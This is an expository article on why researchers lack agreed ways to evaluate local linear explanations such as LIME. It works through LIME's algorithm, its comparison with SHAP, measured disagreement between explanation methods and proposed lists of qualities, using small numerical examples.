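# Why there is no consensus on how to evaluate local linear explanations such as LIME

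## What does LIME compute, and what is there to evaluate?

A local linear explanation explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model by giving each of the input's features a weight. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method for producing one, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). More than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025). Researchers still disagree about how to tell a good local linear explanation from a bad one. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) found little consensus on how to evaluate explanations quantitatively and no shared definition of what an explanation should be. To follow the disagreement, it helps to know what LIME calculates and how much it leaves for the user to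 decide.

People need such methods because a random forest with a thousand trees, or a neural network with millions of parameters, turns an input into an output through more steps than a person can follow. Even a classifier that is accurate on held-out data can rely on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly. When they ran LIME on one of its predictions, the words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new set of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

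LIME approximates a model, f, near one input. It treats f as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. LIME runs f on altered copies of the input and uses regression to fit a weighted sum, g, to the outputs. This g is called the local surrogate, and its weights are the explanation. Because g is fitted only to match f around that input, it may be quite wrong about f elsewhere. Feature attribution is a wider term for any explanation that gives each feature a number for its part in a prediction, whether or not the number comes from a surrogate.

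### From an input to a list of weights

LIME first describes the input in terms a person can understand. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which are long vectors of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so LIME describes the text by the words it contains. It describes a picture by its superpixels, which are patches of similar, adjoining pixels. In both cases the input x becomes a string of ones, x′, with a one for each word or patch present.

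LIME then builds a neighbourhood of altered copies by switching some of the ones to zero, choosing at random how many parts to keep and which. A zero deletes a word or greys out a patch. LIME runs f on each altered text or picture z, and the surrogate has to match the output f(z), which for a classifier is the probability of one class. Copies closer to x count for more. Each has the weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows.

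Formally, LIME looks through a class G of simple models for the surrogate with the smallest sum of two terms:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L is the weighted squared error over the neighbours, and Ω is a penalty for complexity:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Ribeiro and colleagues take G to be the linear models, g(z′) = w·z′. They make Ω infinite for any g with more than K non-zero weights and zero otherwise, which limits the explanation to K features. Because finding the best K features exactly is intractable, they choose K features with the Lasso, a regression that drives weak weights to zero, and then fit the weights of those features by least squares.

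The resulting weights are predictions about f that anyone with access to f can check. An introductory post in the code repository (copied on uithub) gives an example from the newsgroup data. A random forest gives one message a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12. With both words removed, the surrogate estimates a probability of 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and according to the post, the forest's actual output is close to that.

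Numerical tables need a different method, because a value such as a person's age can't simply be deleted. By default, the reference code divides each numerical column into four bins at its quartiles. For every neighbour, it draws a bin in each column according to how often the bins occur in the training data, then draws a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution. The model f receives these values, while the surrogate receives a one for each column where the neighbour shares the bin of x and a zero for each column where it does not. The version of the module at Hugging Face's *lime tabular* also computes the distances from these ones and zeros.

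The resulting neighbourhood is wide. In each column, a neighbour has about a one in four chance of falling in the same bin as x. For a table with four columns, such as the iris measurements in the tutorial on nbviewer, about one neighbour in 256 shares all four bins with x, or about 20 out of 5,000. With ten columns the proportion is about one in a million, so a typical run has none apart from x itself. The default weighting does little to correct this, since a neighbour that shares no bins with x still has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for x, however many columns there are.

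The weight of a binned feature compares the instance's bin with the other bins, so its sign can differ from that of the slope. Suppose a model has a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and f(x) = x. For x = 0.45, the bin runs from 0.25 to 0.50. The average output is 0.375 inside the bin and 0.542 outside it, so plain least squares gives the feature a weight of −0.17, although f rises with x everywhere. The negative weight correctly shows that the average output is lower in this bin than across the other three, but it would be wrong to infer that raising x slightly would lower the output.

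Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the general case for a linear f. The average weights are proportional to the partial derivatives of f, which they see as a point in LIME's favor because it picks up features that matter. However, the proportionality factor depends on where the bin lies and can be negative under their formula. They also proved that the surrogate's error at x is not zero in general. In the small example, the surrogate gives 0.375 for every x in the bin, while f(0.45) is 0.45.

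The code departs from the 2016 paper in several other respects:

| Step | 2016 paper | Reference code, default for tables |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neighbours | 5,000 in a timing example, 15,000 in simulated experiments | 5,000 |
| Weight of a neighbour | exp(−D²/σ²) | square root of exp(−D²/σ²), with σ = 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Choice of K features | Lasso | one at a time by best fit if K is 6 or less, otherwise the largest weights |
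| Final fit | least squares | ridge regression with penalty 1 |
| K | 10 in simulated experiments | 10 |

Ridge regression adds the sum of the squared weights to the error and so pulls every weight towards zero. For images, LIME's documentation gives different defaults, with 1,000 neighbours, a kernel width of 0.25 and cosine distance.

Even careful descriptions of LIME differ slightly from the reference code. Amparore and colleagues describe a neighbourhood of normally distributed copies centred on x, but the code produces this only if the user turns the bins off and another option on. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as 0.75 times the number of columns, but the code uses 0.75 times the square root of that number. Other packages use different settings. Captum, a library for PyTorch models, uses 50 neighbours by default, and DIANNA's *lime_tabular* sets the width to 25 for a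 table of any size. Under the reference code's formula, a width of 25 on ten binned columns gives the farthest possible neighbour 99% of the weight of x, so all neighbours count almost equally. Each finding about LIME is therefore about the particular configuration tested.

### Three neighbours and a wrong decision

A case small enough for a pocket calculator shows how the fit can go astray. Let f have one numerical feature, and let the surrogate use it as it stands, without bins. The input is x = 5, and the neighbourhood has three points:

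| Feature value | Output of f | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.5 |

Without the ridge penalty, the best line passes through the weighted averages. For the feature that average is 5. For the outputs it is (0.5·0.20 + 1·0.46 + 0.5·0.94)/2 = 0.515. The slope is the weighted sum of (value − 5) times output, divided by the weighted sum of (value − 5)²:

(−0.5·0.20 + 0.5·0.94) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.37

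So g(x) = 0.515 + 0.37·(x − 5), and at the input itself g(5) = 0.515, whereas f(5) = 0.46.

Now suppose that f approves a loan when its output exceeds 0.5. The model would then reject this loan, while the surrogate would approve it. A reader who takes the weight as the reason for the model's decision would therefore be explaining a decision the model did not make. Amparore and colleagues list explanations for the wrong label among the defects they found in practice. Yet the surrogate fits very well by the usual measure, with an R² of 0.96. It misses each of the three outputs by 0.055 and accounts for 96% of their weighted variance. The mismatch is possible because the objective does not require g to agree with f at x. The input is just one of the fitted points, although it has a large weight, and because f curves upwards here, the two outer points lift the line above it.

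How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the explanation. The output of f rises by 0.26 between 4 and 5 and by 0.48 between 5 and 6, so a slope of 0.37 has the right sign and is a fair average of how f responds to the feature. But an applicant who used the surrogate to find out how to get the loan would wrongly conclude that no change was needed.

The ridge penalty does not help. A penalty of 1 halves the slope to 0.37/(1 + 1) = 0.185 and leaves g(5) at 0.515. The slope halves only because there are just three points. With thousands of neighbours, the sums in the slope formula grow while the penalty stays at 1, so the slope returns to about 0.37.

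### SHAP as the usual comparison

Studies of LIME commonly set it beside SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. A feature that is absent from the team takes a baseline value, often its average in the data. As Amparore and colleagues set it out, the contribution of feature i is

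φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (F − |S| − 1)! / F! ] · ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

Here F is the number of features, and S ranges over every set of features that excludes i. The term f(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. The formula averages the change in output when i is switched from its baseline to its actual value, over every order in which the features can be switched one at a time.

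Suppose a model has two features, A and B. Its output is 0.30 with both at baseline, 0.40 with only A at its actual value, 0.35 with only B at its actual value, and 0.60 with both at their actual values. Feature A adds 0.10 if it changes first and 0.25 if it changes second, so its average contribution is 0.175. Feature B adds 0.20 if it changes second and 0.05 if it changes first, for an average of 0.125. The baseline output plus the contributions equals the prediction, 0.30 + 0.175 + 0.125 = 0.60, and this holds for any f. To turn the contributions into the weights of a linear surrogate, Amparore and colleagues divide each one by the feature's difference from its baseline. The surrogate, with its features measured from the baseline, then agrees with f at x, which LIME does not guarantee.

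The property holds only when every feature is kept. A person with thirty contributions to look at will usually want only the top few, and those no longer add up to the model's output. In the small example, keeping only A gives a sum of 0.475. With a threshold of 0.5, the model's decision is yes but the shortened explanation implies no. The three-point example had the same fault for a different reason.

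The exact formula also needs the model's output for 2^F sets of features, which is over a million sets for 20 features. KernelExplainer, the general-purpose version of SHAP, stops by default at 2F + 2,048 sets (2,088 for 20 features) and estimates the contributions from those. With more than 11 features, users therefore normally get an approximation. Even exact SHAP values are not directly comparable with LIME's, because LIME measures the effect of changes around x, while SHAP measures the effect of departing from the baseline.

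### What a score can be about

A researcher may be evaluating a single explanation, the method that produced it, the model f, or the explanation's effect on a person who reads it. It is not always clear which of these a published score measures.

An explanation is a list of weights for one input. With each list, the reference code returns two numbers that help to judge it, the weighted R² and the surrogate's output at x. In the three-point example, the fit looks excellent, with a weighted R² of 0.96, but the surrogate's output of 0.515 is on the wrong side of the threshold.

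Judging a method requires many inputs and fixed settings. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, so that they knew which features mattered, and found that LIME recovered over 90% of these on average. This is good evidence for LIME with their settings on models that simple, but little evidence about a run with 50 neighbours on a deep network.

Judging the model is a separate task. Amparore and colleagues distinguish the user, who is given f and wants to know whether to accept the explanation of a particular decision, from the developer, who is still choosing among models and may prefer one that surrogates can approximate closely. For the developer, a low average score counts against the model. But a bad model can have a good explanation. The list of header words from the newsgroup classifier looks absurd because the classifier relied on them,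 so marking the explanation down as implausible would penalise it for being accurate.

This makes it hard to find the cause of a poor score. If the R² for some input is 0.4, the random sample of neighbours may have been unlucky. The settings may also be at fault, since binning alone produced an error in the earlier example, even for a model as simple as f(x) = x. Or f may be too nonlinear near x for any linear explanation to be faithful, a possibility Ribeiro and colleagues concede. They also give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no list of image patches can express because the tint covers all of them. Knab and colleagues observe that when explanations vary, the recipient cannot tell whether the instability comes from the explainer or from the model. A researcher can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, first the random sample,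 then the settings, and finally replacing f with a model of known form, but it seems doubtful that many users could do the same.

An accurate explanation can still mislead readers, as it would anyone who took the −0.17 above for a slope. Its effect on readers can also be hard to score. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. All the students saw the two versions in the same order, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the change. The fall in trust was a success only because the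 classifier was bad, and the same fall would have been a failure with a sound classifier, so evaluators have to judge the model before they can use a change in trust to score LIME.

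## Why is there no agreed definition of an explanation?

To score an explanation, an evaluator needs some idea of what a correct one would be, and researchers have several. They may take an explanation to be a true statement about how the model behaves, an approximation of the model by a simpler function, a fair division of credit among the features, an account of causes, or whatever helps a person understand. The same list of feature weights can be good by one of these standards and bad by another.

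Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives an example where these definitions lead to different judgments. A model predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia, and it gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. Suppose that a local linear explanation of this model gives asthma a negative weight. The weight is correct as a statement about the model. The explanation is a good approximation only if its whole weighted sum is close to the model's output for similar patients. If the weight is meant to be asthma's share of the credit for the prediction, its size depends on which patient is used for comparison. The weight is wrong as an account of causes, because it credits asthma with a reduction in risk that came from the treatment. A doctor who did not know about the treatment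 might form a false belief about asthma.

Lipton concluded that "interpretability" had no formal technical meaning and covered several distinct ideas. He argued that people ask for it when accuracy on test data doesn't capture something they care about, such as whether the model is fair, whether it will work in new conditions, or whether it can help identify possible causes. He also doubted that a linear model is interpretable just because it is linear. For example, the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy.

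*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) as a response to the same lack of consensus. According to the summary in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), the 2017 paper sorts evaluations by how much people take part. Experts may do real tasks with the explanations, lay people may do simplified tasks, or a formula may score the explanations without human participants. These categories help researchers plan an evaluation, but they do not settle what makes an explanation correct.

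### Two attempts at a definition

Philosophers and social scientists have studied explanation for much longer than AI researchers have, as Miller pointed out in *Explanation in artificial intelligence* (2019). Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, tried to merge four existing definitions from research on explainable software systems. All four tie an explanation to a person's understanding, but some require more than others. Köhl and colleagues require information that makes any representative of a target group understand the matter, while Chazette requires only that it contribute to someone's understanding. Leue and colleagues chose the weaker requirement and define an explanation as information that contributes to a representative of a target group understanding something, in a given context and with a given goal. In one of their examples, an app tells a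 coffee machine's owner that an order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself.

After working through two invented traffic scenarios, they made the definition stricter, requiring the information to be provably correct and to contribute measurably to understanding.

Leue and colleagues were writing about software systems in general, and the stricter version of their definition fits LIME badly. It would require the explanation to follow from provably correct models of the system, which people who use LIME on a black box do not normally have. They could prove that a list of weights is the best fit to 5,000 particular neighbours, but most readers take the list to mean more than that. The definition also makes evaluation awkward. If only correct information counts as an explanation, no explanation can be wrong, and a researcher comparing good explanations with bad ones needs another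 name for the bad ones. Measuring a contribution to understanding also requires an agreed account of understanding, and Leue and colleagues acknowledge that there is none. They settle for saying that a person understands something if they have one or more relevant abilities, such as being able to interpret information about it.

The idea of a fair division of credit has a more exact definition. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the four conditions behind the Shapley value, on which SHAP rests:

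- The shares add up to the total.
- Two features that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares.
- A feature that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- If the quantity to divide is a weighted sum of two other quantities, each feature's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in those two.

Shapley proved in 1953 that only one formula meets all four conditions for dividing credit fairly. But the proof applies only after someone has decided what the model's output would be with a feature absent. Sarpong and Commey cite Sundararajan and Najmi, who found that four different "Shapley values" were in use for explaining models and that these values disagree even on simple examples. The theorem also gives no reason to think that the reader wants to know each feature's fair share of the credit.

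### One applicant, two rankings

Amparore and colleagues point out that LIME's numbers measure changes near x, while SHAP's measure departures from the baseline. The two methods can therefore rank the same features differently, even though people read both sets of numbers as importance.

A small loan model can show the difference. Its score rises by 0.1 for every 10,000 of income up to 50,000 and is flat after that. It also rises by 0.04 for every year the applicant has lived at the same address. With income in units of 10,000,

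f = 0.1 · min(income, 5) + 0.04 · years

The applicant earns 70,000 and has lived at her address for three years, so her score is 0.50 + 0.12 = 0.62. The baseline applicant earns 30,000 and has lived at their address for two years, which gives a score of 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38.

Suppose LIME uses the raw features, without bins or a ridge penalty, and is fitted to neighbours with incomes between 60,000 and 80,000 and two to four years at the address. f does not change with income in this range, so it equals 0.50 + 0.04 · years throughout the neighbourhood. The two terms of f are added together, so the order in which SHAP switches the features makes no difference.

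| | Income | Years at address |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 70,000 | 3 |
| Baseline | 30,000 | 2 |
| LIME weight | 0 per 10,000 | 0.04 per year |
| SHAP contribution | 0.20 | 0.04 |

LIME ranks the address first and SHAP ranks income first. Neither ranking is an error, because LIME's surrogate matches f exactly at x and every neighbour, and the SHAP contributions add up to the difference between 0.62 and 0.38.

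Suppose the bank approves scores above 0.5. If the applicant asks why she got the loan when the baseline applicant would not, the answer is her income. She would score 0.42 with the baseline income and her own three years at her address, and 0.58 with her own income and the baseline two years. If she asks what would raise her score further, the answer is more time at her address, because another year adds 0.04 and another 10,000 of income adds nothing.

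An explanation depends on the method's settings as much as on the method. LIME's weight for income rises from 0 to 0.02 if its neighbours include every combination of incomes of 30,000, 50,000, 70,000, 90,000 and 110,000 with two, three and four years, and all neighbours count equally. SHAP gives income a contribution of zero and ranks the address first, as LIME does, if the baseline income is 60,000 instead of 30,000. Moshkovitz and colleagues count the role of such settings among the field's missing definitions. LIME's user has to choose a neighbourhood, but it is not explicit which aspect of the explanation that choice is meant to control.

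### How often methods disagreed in 2022

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree on real data. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about which features mattered most, the order of the features, or their signs. Almost none compared the numbers themselves, since 24 of the 25 thought that values from different methods were not directly comparable.

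Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if it has both. The other two measures are Spearman's rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order, each computed over any chosen set of features. In the loan example with k = 2, feature agreement is 1 because there are only two features to list, while rank agreement is 0.

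They then applied six methods to models trained on a collection of news texts, a set of photographs and two tables. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (SHAP's general-purpose version) and four that use the model's gradient, the slope of its output with respect to each feature. One table, COMPAS, has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On the news texts, with k = 11 words, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over image patches, but two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels.

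Random sampling probably explains little of this. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations hardly changed, and for COMPAS they calculated the SHAP values exactly from all 128 sets of features. Some of the scores are still hard to interpret. With k = 5 on COMPAS, for example, any two selections of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6 however much the methods differed.

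A further 25 people, about half of them from universities, each looked at five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which explanation in each pair they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement involving KernelSHAP, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time. They chose Gradient × Input, one of the gradient methods, in only 7.0% of the disagreements involving it. About a third of their reasons were about the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants said they met disagreements in their own work. Half of these had a personal rule for choosing a method, 36% described no way of resolving the disagreements, and 14% suggested a measure such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues' headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these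 14 people.

### Is disagreement a fault?

Krishna and colleagues compared neural networks with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and found similar or stronger disagreement for the neural networks. They suggested that complex models make the true explanation harder to find, so the methods produce different false ones. This assumes that there is one true explanation, but the loan example has two because there are two questions.

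Sarpong and Commey reject the assumption. They hold that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because every method has to make choices that the model does not dictate. They sort these into five:

| Choice | What it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP can substitute baseline values or values that usually occur with the other features |
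| Reference | What to compare the input with | Zero, or the average of the data |
| Path | The route from the reference to the input | Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a straight line |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered copies count as local | LIME's neighbourhood |
| Conservation rule | What quantity to pass back through a network, layer by layer | Layer-wise relevance propagation keeps the total equal to the output |

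Their example is f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. With a baseline of (1, 0), only x₂ differs from the input, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit, even though the model and the prediction are the same.

The same scheme shows how close LIME and SHAP are. Both can fit a weighted sum to copies of the input with some features switched off, and KernelSHAP amounts to LIME with a particular weighting and no penalty. For d features, a copy with s of them switched on has the weight

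(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of d. With four features, a copy with one feature off and a copy with three off both have a weight of 0.25, and a copy with two off has 0.125. LIME would give the copy with three off less weight than the copy with one off, because it is farther from x. For the copies with all features on or all off, the SHAP formula gives an infinite weight, so the fit has to match f exactly there.

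Specialists disagree about which value function to use. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favoured substituting values regardless of how the features vary together, because the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred values consistent with the other features, at least for risk management, because substituting values freely means running the model on inputs that would never occur. Under either choice, a weight such as the one on asthma in the pneumonia model describes the model, not a cause in the world.

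Sarpong and Commey conclude from this that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Otherwise, it reflects differences in those choices. This principle is a good reason not to read every conflict as a failure, and it accounts for the loan example.

That claim seems too strong as stated, though. If f were linear, dividing each SHAP contribution by the feature's departure from the baseline would give the same weights as LIME without bins or penalties. For the loan applicant, this division gives income a weight of 0.20/4 = 0.05 per 10,000, while LIME gives it 0. The gap exists because the model's score stops rising at an income of 50,000. Readers can therefore learn something about the model from a disagreement even when the methods made different choices, but only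 if they know what those choices were, which may often not be the case.

### What papers define and what users check

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked how many researchers define what they are trying to produce. They collected 617 papers on explainability from three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, between 2023 and 2025. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims. According to its answers, 11% of the papers formally defined explainability or interpretability, 77% proposed a new method, and 11% included a study with human users. About 20% emphasised theory, but on closer inspection the theory mostly concerned side issues.

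These figures are rough. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. If Gemini wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of the papers without a formal definition, it would report definitions in 12% of papers even if none had one. Twenty-five answers spread over 20 questions are too few to show whether the error on that question was so high. The true share could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to somewhat more than the reported 11%, but an error of this size cannot explain the gap between 11% and 77%. The papers also covered much more than local linear explanations, since only 18% were mainly about feature attribution or the related heat maps for images. The low number of user studies may partly reflect the choice of conferences, because researchers in human-computer interaction run more user studies and publish elsewhere.

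The same team surveyed people who had used explanation methods. They received 43 replies and excluded nine from people who had used only models that are interpretable by design. About 71% of the remaining 34 worked in academia. Fifteen of the 34 (44.1%) said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Only 35.3% had used a quantitative measure, and 23.5% had not evaluated correctness at all, some of them because the explanations matched their expectations. Even in a random sample, 15 out of 34 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 29% to 61%, and this sample was not random. Still, the result fits what Krishna and colleagues heard four years earlier.

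Even so, about three quarters of the 34 respondents said that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to reply, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. But some respondents may have had a purpose that did not require a formal check, such as getting ideas about patterns in their data.

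### The case for several definitions

More than half of the respondents gave each of three purposes: understanding patterns in data, increasing trust, and debugging or improving a model. Many gave several. One definition is unlikely to suit all these purposes, so on this view the lack of a single definition is not a defect. For example, a developer looking for a fault may want to know which features change the model's output near an input, while a rejected loan applicant may want to know how she differs from people who got the loan.

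Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to specify what they are explaining and to whom, and don't ask for a single definition either. They offer a checklist for this, as do Sarpong and Commey. Moshkovitz and colleagues' model of good practice is the counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction. People can dispute whether such an explanation is useful, but they know what would make it wrong.

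Some researchers would rather let definitions emerge from practice, the way much of deep learning theory followed methods that already worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that predictive accuracy gave deep learning a clear measure of progress, and that explanation research has no equivalent. Their reply is persuasive for methods that claim to be better in general, but less so for a method that serves a narrow task whose success is easy to observe.

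Accepting several definitions carries a risk, because someone who chooses the definition after seeing the results can defend almost any list of weights. Many participants in Krishna and colleagues' study chose the explanation that matched their intuition. The definition therefore has to come before the results, and the reader has to know what it is. If the bank told the applicant, based on the SHAP weight of 0.05, that another 10,000 of income would raise her score by 0.05, it would be wrong even though the SHAP calculation is correct.

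## Which qualities should a local surrogate explanation have?

Without an agreed definition of an explanation, researchers list qualities that a good one should have and look for ways to check them. The lists overlap a good deal, but they give the same quality different names and sometimes use a name in more than one sense. Often no explanation can have every quality on a list.

### Readable, faithful and usable on any model

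When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they asked for four qualities. First, an explanation should be interpretable to its reader. Nobody can make sense of a weighted sum of thousands of features, even if they can inspect every weight. A specialist may be able to follow a small Bayesian network (a diagram of how variables depend on each other), while a lay reader may prefer a few weighted features. Second, an explanation should have local fidelity, meaning that it matches the model's behaviour near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues did not ask for a complete match, because often only a full description of the model could provide one. Third, the method should work on any model, including kinds that do not exist yet. Fourth, the user should get a global perspective on the model, so they proposed SP-LIME, a procedure that picks a set of representative inputs and shows their explanations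 together.

Of the four qualities Ribeiro and colleagues list, only interpretability and local fidelity can separate a good LIME explanation from a bad one. LIME works on any model by design, so all its explanations are model-agnostic, and a global perspective is a quality of a collection of explanations. LIME's objective has one term for each of the other two qualities, Ω for the explanation's complexity and L for the error of its fit. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME was fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples get less weight, but they did not make stability a requirement, while later researchers did.

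### Requirements stated as equations

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, wrote their criteria as mathematical conditions. The conditions apply to explanations of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₘz′ₘ

where each z′ is one if the feature is present and zero if it is absent. LIME's explanations of texts and pictures have this form. There are three conditions:

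- **Local accuracy:** g(x′) = f(x), so the constant and the contributions of the features present add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input itself has a contribution of zero.
- **Consistency:** suppose that a model changes from f to f′, and that switching on feature i now adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other features are on. The contribution of i must then be at least as large for f′ as for f.

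Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley values meet all three properties. LIME's distance weights and penalty are heuristic choices that do not produce Shapley values, so Lundberg and Lee concluded that LIME must violate local accuracy, consistency or both. The three-neighbour example showed the kind of mismatch that local accuracy rules out.

The conditions are weaker than they look. All six methods that Lundberg and Lee reviewed already met missingness, which has no effect when x′ is a string of ones, as it is in LIME. Like Shapley's own theorem, the proof does not specify what the model would output if a feature were absent. Local accuracy concerns a single point, so a surrogate can meet it and still be wrong about every altered copy of the input.

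Honegger's (2018) master's thesis, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, proposed three axioms that compare explanations with one another. Identity requires that the same input get the same explanation every time, separability that different inputs get different explanations, and stability that similar inputs get similar explanations. To check stability for numerical predictions, Honegger ranked the other inputs by their distance from a given input, ranked their explanations by their distance from that input's explanation, and required a positive correlation between the two rankings.

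Honegger tested LIME and SHAP on a model of Seattle house prices. LIME failed the identity test for all 5,355 houses because it draws new neighbours on every run, while SHAP passed for every house. Honegger did not accept a fixed random seed as a remedy. The average rank correlation was 0.49 for LIME and 0.70 for SHAP. In a second data set of 218,115 records of machines that might fail, Honegger counted 22,163 violations of separability for LIME and 312 for SHAP. The thesis reports a success rate of 88.69% for LIME on this data set, but these counts give 89.84%.

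Separability is a doubtful requirement for a method such as LIME. If f = 2x₁ + 3x₂, LIME without bins or a penalty correctly gives the weights 2 and 3 for every input, but every pair of different inputs then violates the axiom because their explanations are identical. Honegger made an exception for features that the model ignores, such as the weather in a fraud detector, but this model uses both features. SHAP satisfies the axiom on the same model because its contributions depend on how far each feature is from its average. The axiom therefore favours SHAP partly because SHAP measures these contributions instead of the model's weights.

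The axioms also do not test whether an explanation depends on the model. A method that returned the input's feature values as "weights" would satisfy identity and separability, and do very well on stability, without ever running the model. Honegger called the axioms necessary but not sufficient, and preferred to treat them as matters of degree. Given the linear model, however, separability does not seem necessary.

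### Longer lists and shared names

Nauta and colleagues proposed one of the most extensive lists, the Co-12, in their review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2023). Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) describe its twelve properties in *Unifying VXAI*, a later review of evaluation measures. Six of them concern the content of an explanation:

- **Correctness:** the weights reflect what the model does.
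- **Completeness:** they cover as much of its reasoning as possible.
- **Consistency:** another run gives the same weights.
- **Continuity:** similar inputs get similar weights.
- **Contrastivity:** the explanation is specific to this prediction and would not serve equally well for another.
- **Covariate complexity:** the features themselves are easy to understand, as patches of a picture are compared with single pixels.

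Another three concern presentation: compactness (the number of features shown), composition (the format) and confidence (whether the explanation comes with any indication of certainty). The last three depend on the user: context (whether the explanation is relevant to the user's particular need), coherence (whether it fits with the user's prior knowledge) and controllability (whether it can be adjusted).

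The title of Nauta and colleagues' review refers to the common habit of showing a few explanations that look right and doing no further evaluation. Dembinsky and colleagues say many studies still do this, and object that researchers can pick favourable examples.

Knab and colleagues adapted the Co-12 for LIME and added five properties: efficiency, scalability, applicability to different models, flexibility across types of data, and complexity of use. They describe each of the 17 properties briefly in words, and some descriptions overlap. For example, efficiency and complexity both cover the computing resources needed, and consistency and continuity both cover slight changes to the input.

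Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers and kept 362 that proposed a measure or a variant of one. They sorted more than 400 measures into 41 groups under seven qualities: fidelity, parsimony, plausibility, coverage, continuity, consistency and efficiency. They left out controllability and composition, which no formula can score without users. They also rejected the idea that different models trained on the same data should have similar explanations, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways.

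Of the 41 groups, 25 can be used on feature attributions. Eighteen measure fidelity directly and three partly, while only two measure coverage, two measure consistency and one measures efficiency. The large number of fidelity groups shows how much researchers care about fidelity. As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, it also shows that they have no accepted way to measure it.

The inconsistent vocabulary is also a problem. For example, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) states that Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy is also known as additivity. The first four rows of this table give different names for one quality, and the last three give different meanings of one word.

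| Quality or word | In one work | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Local concordance: surrogate and model agree at the input | "local accuracy" (Lundberg and Lee) | "additivity" (*Explainable AI for Trees*) |
| Input robustness: similar inputs have similar explanations | "stability" (Honegger) | "continuity" (Dembinsky and colleagues) |
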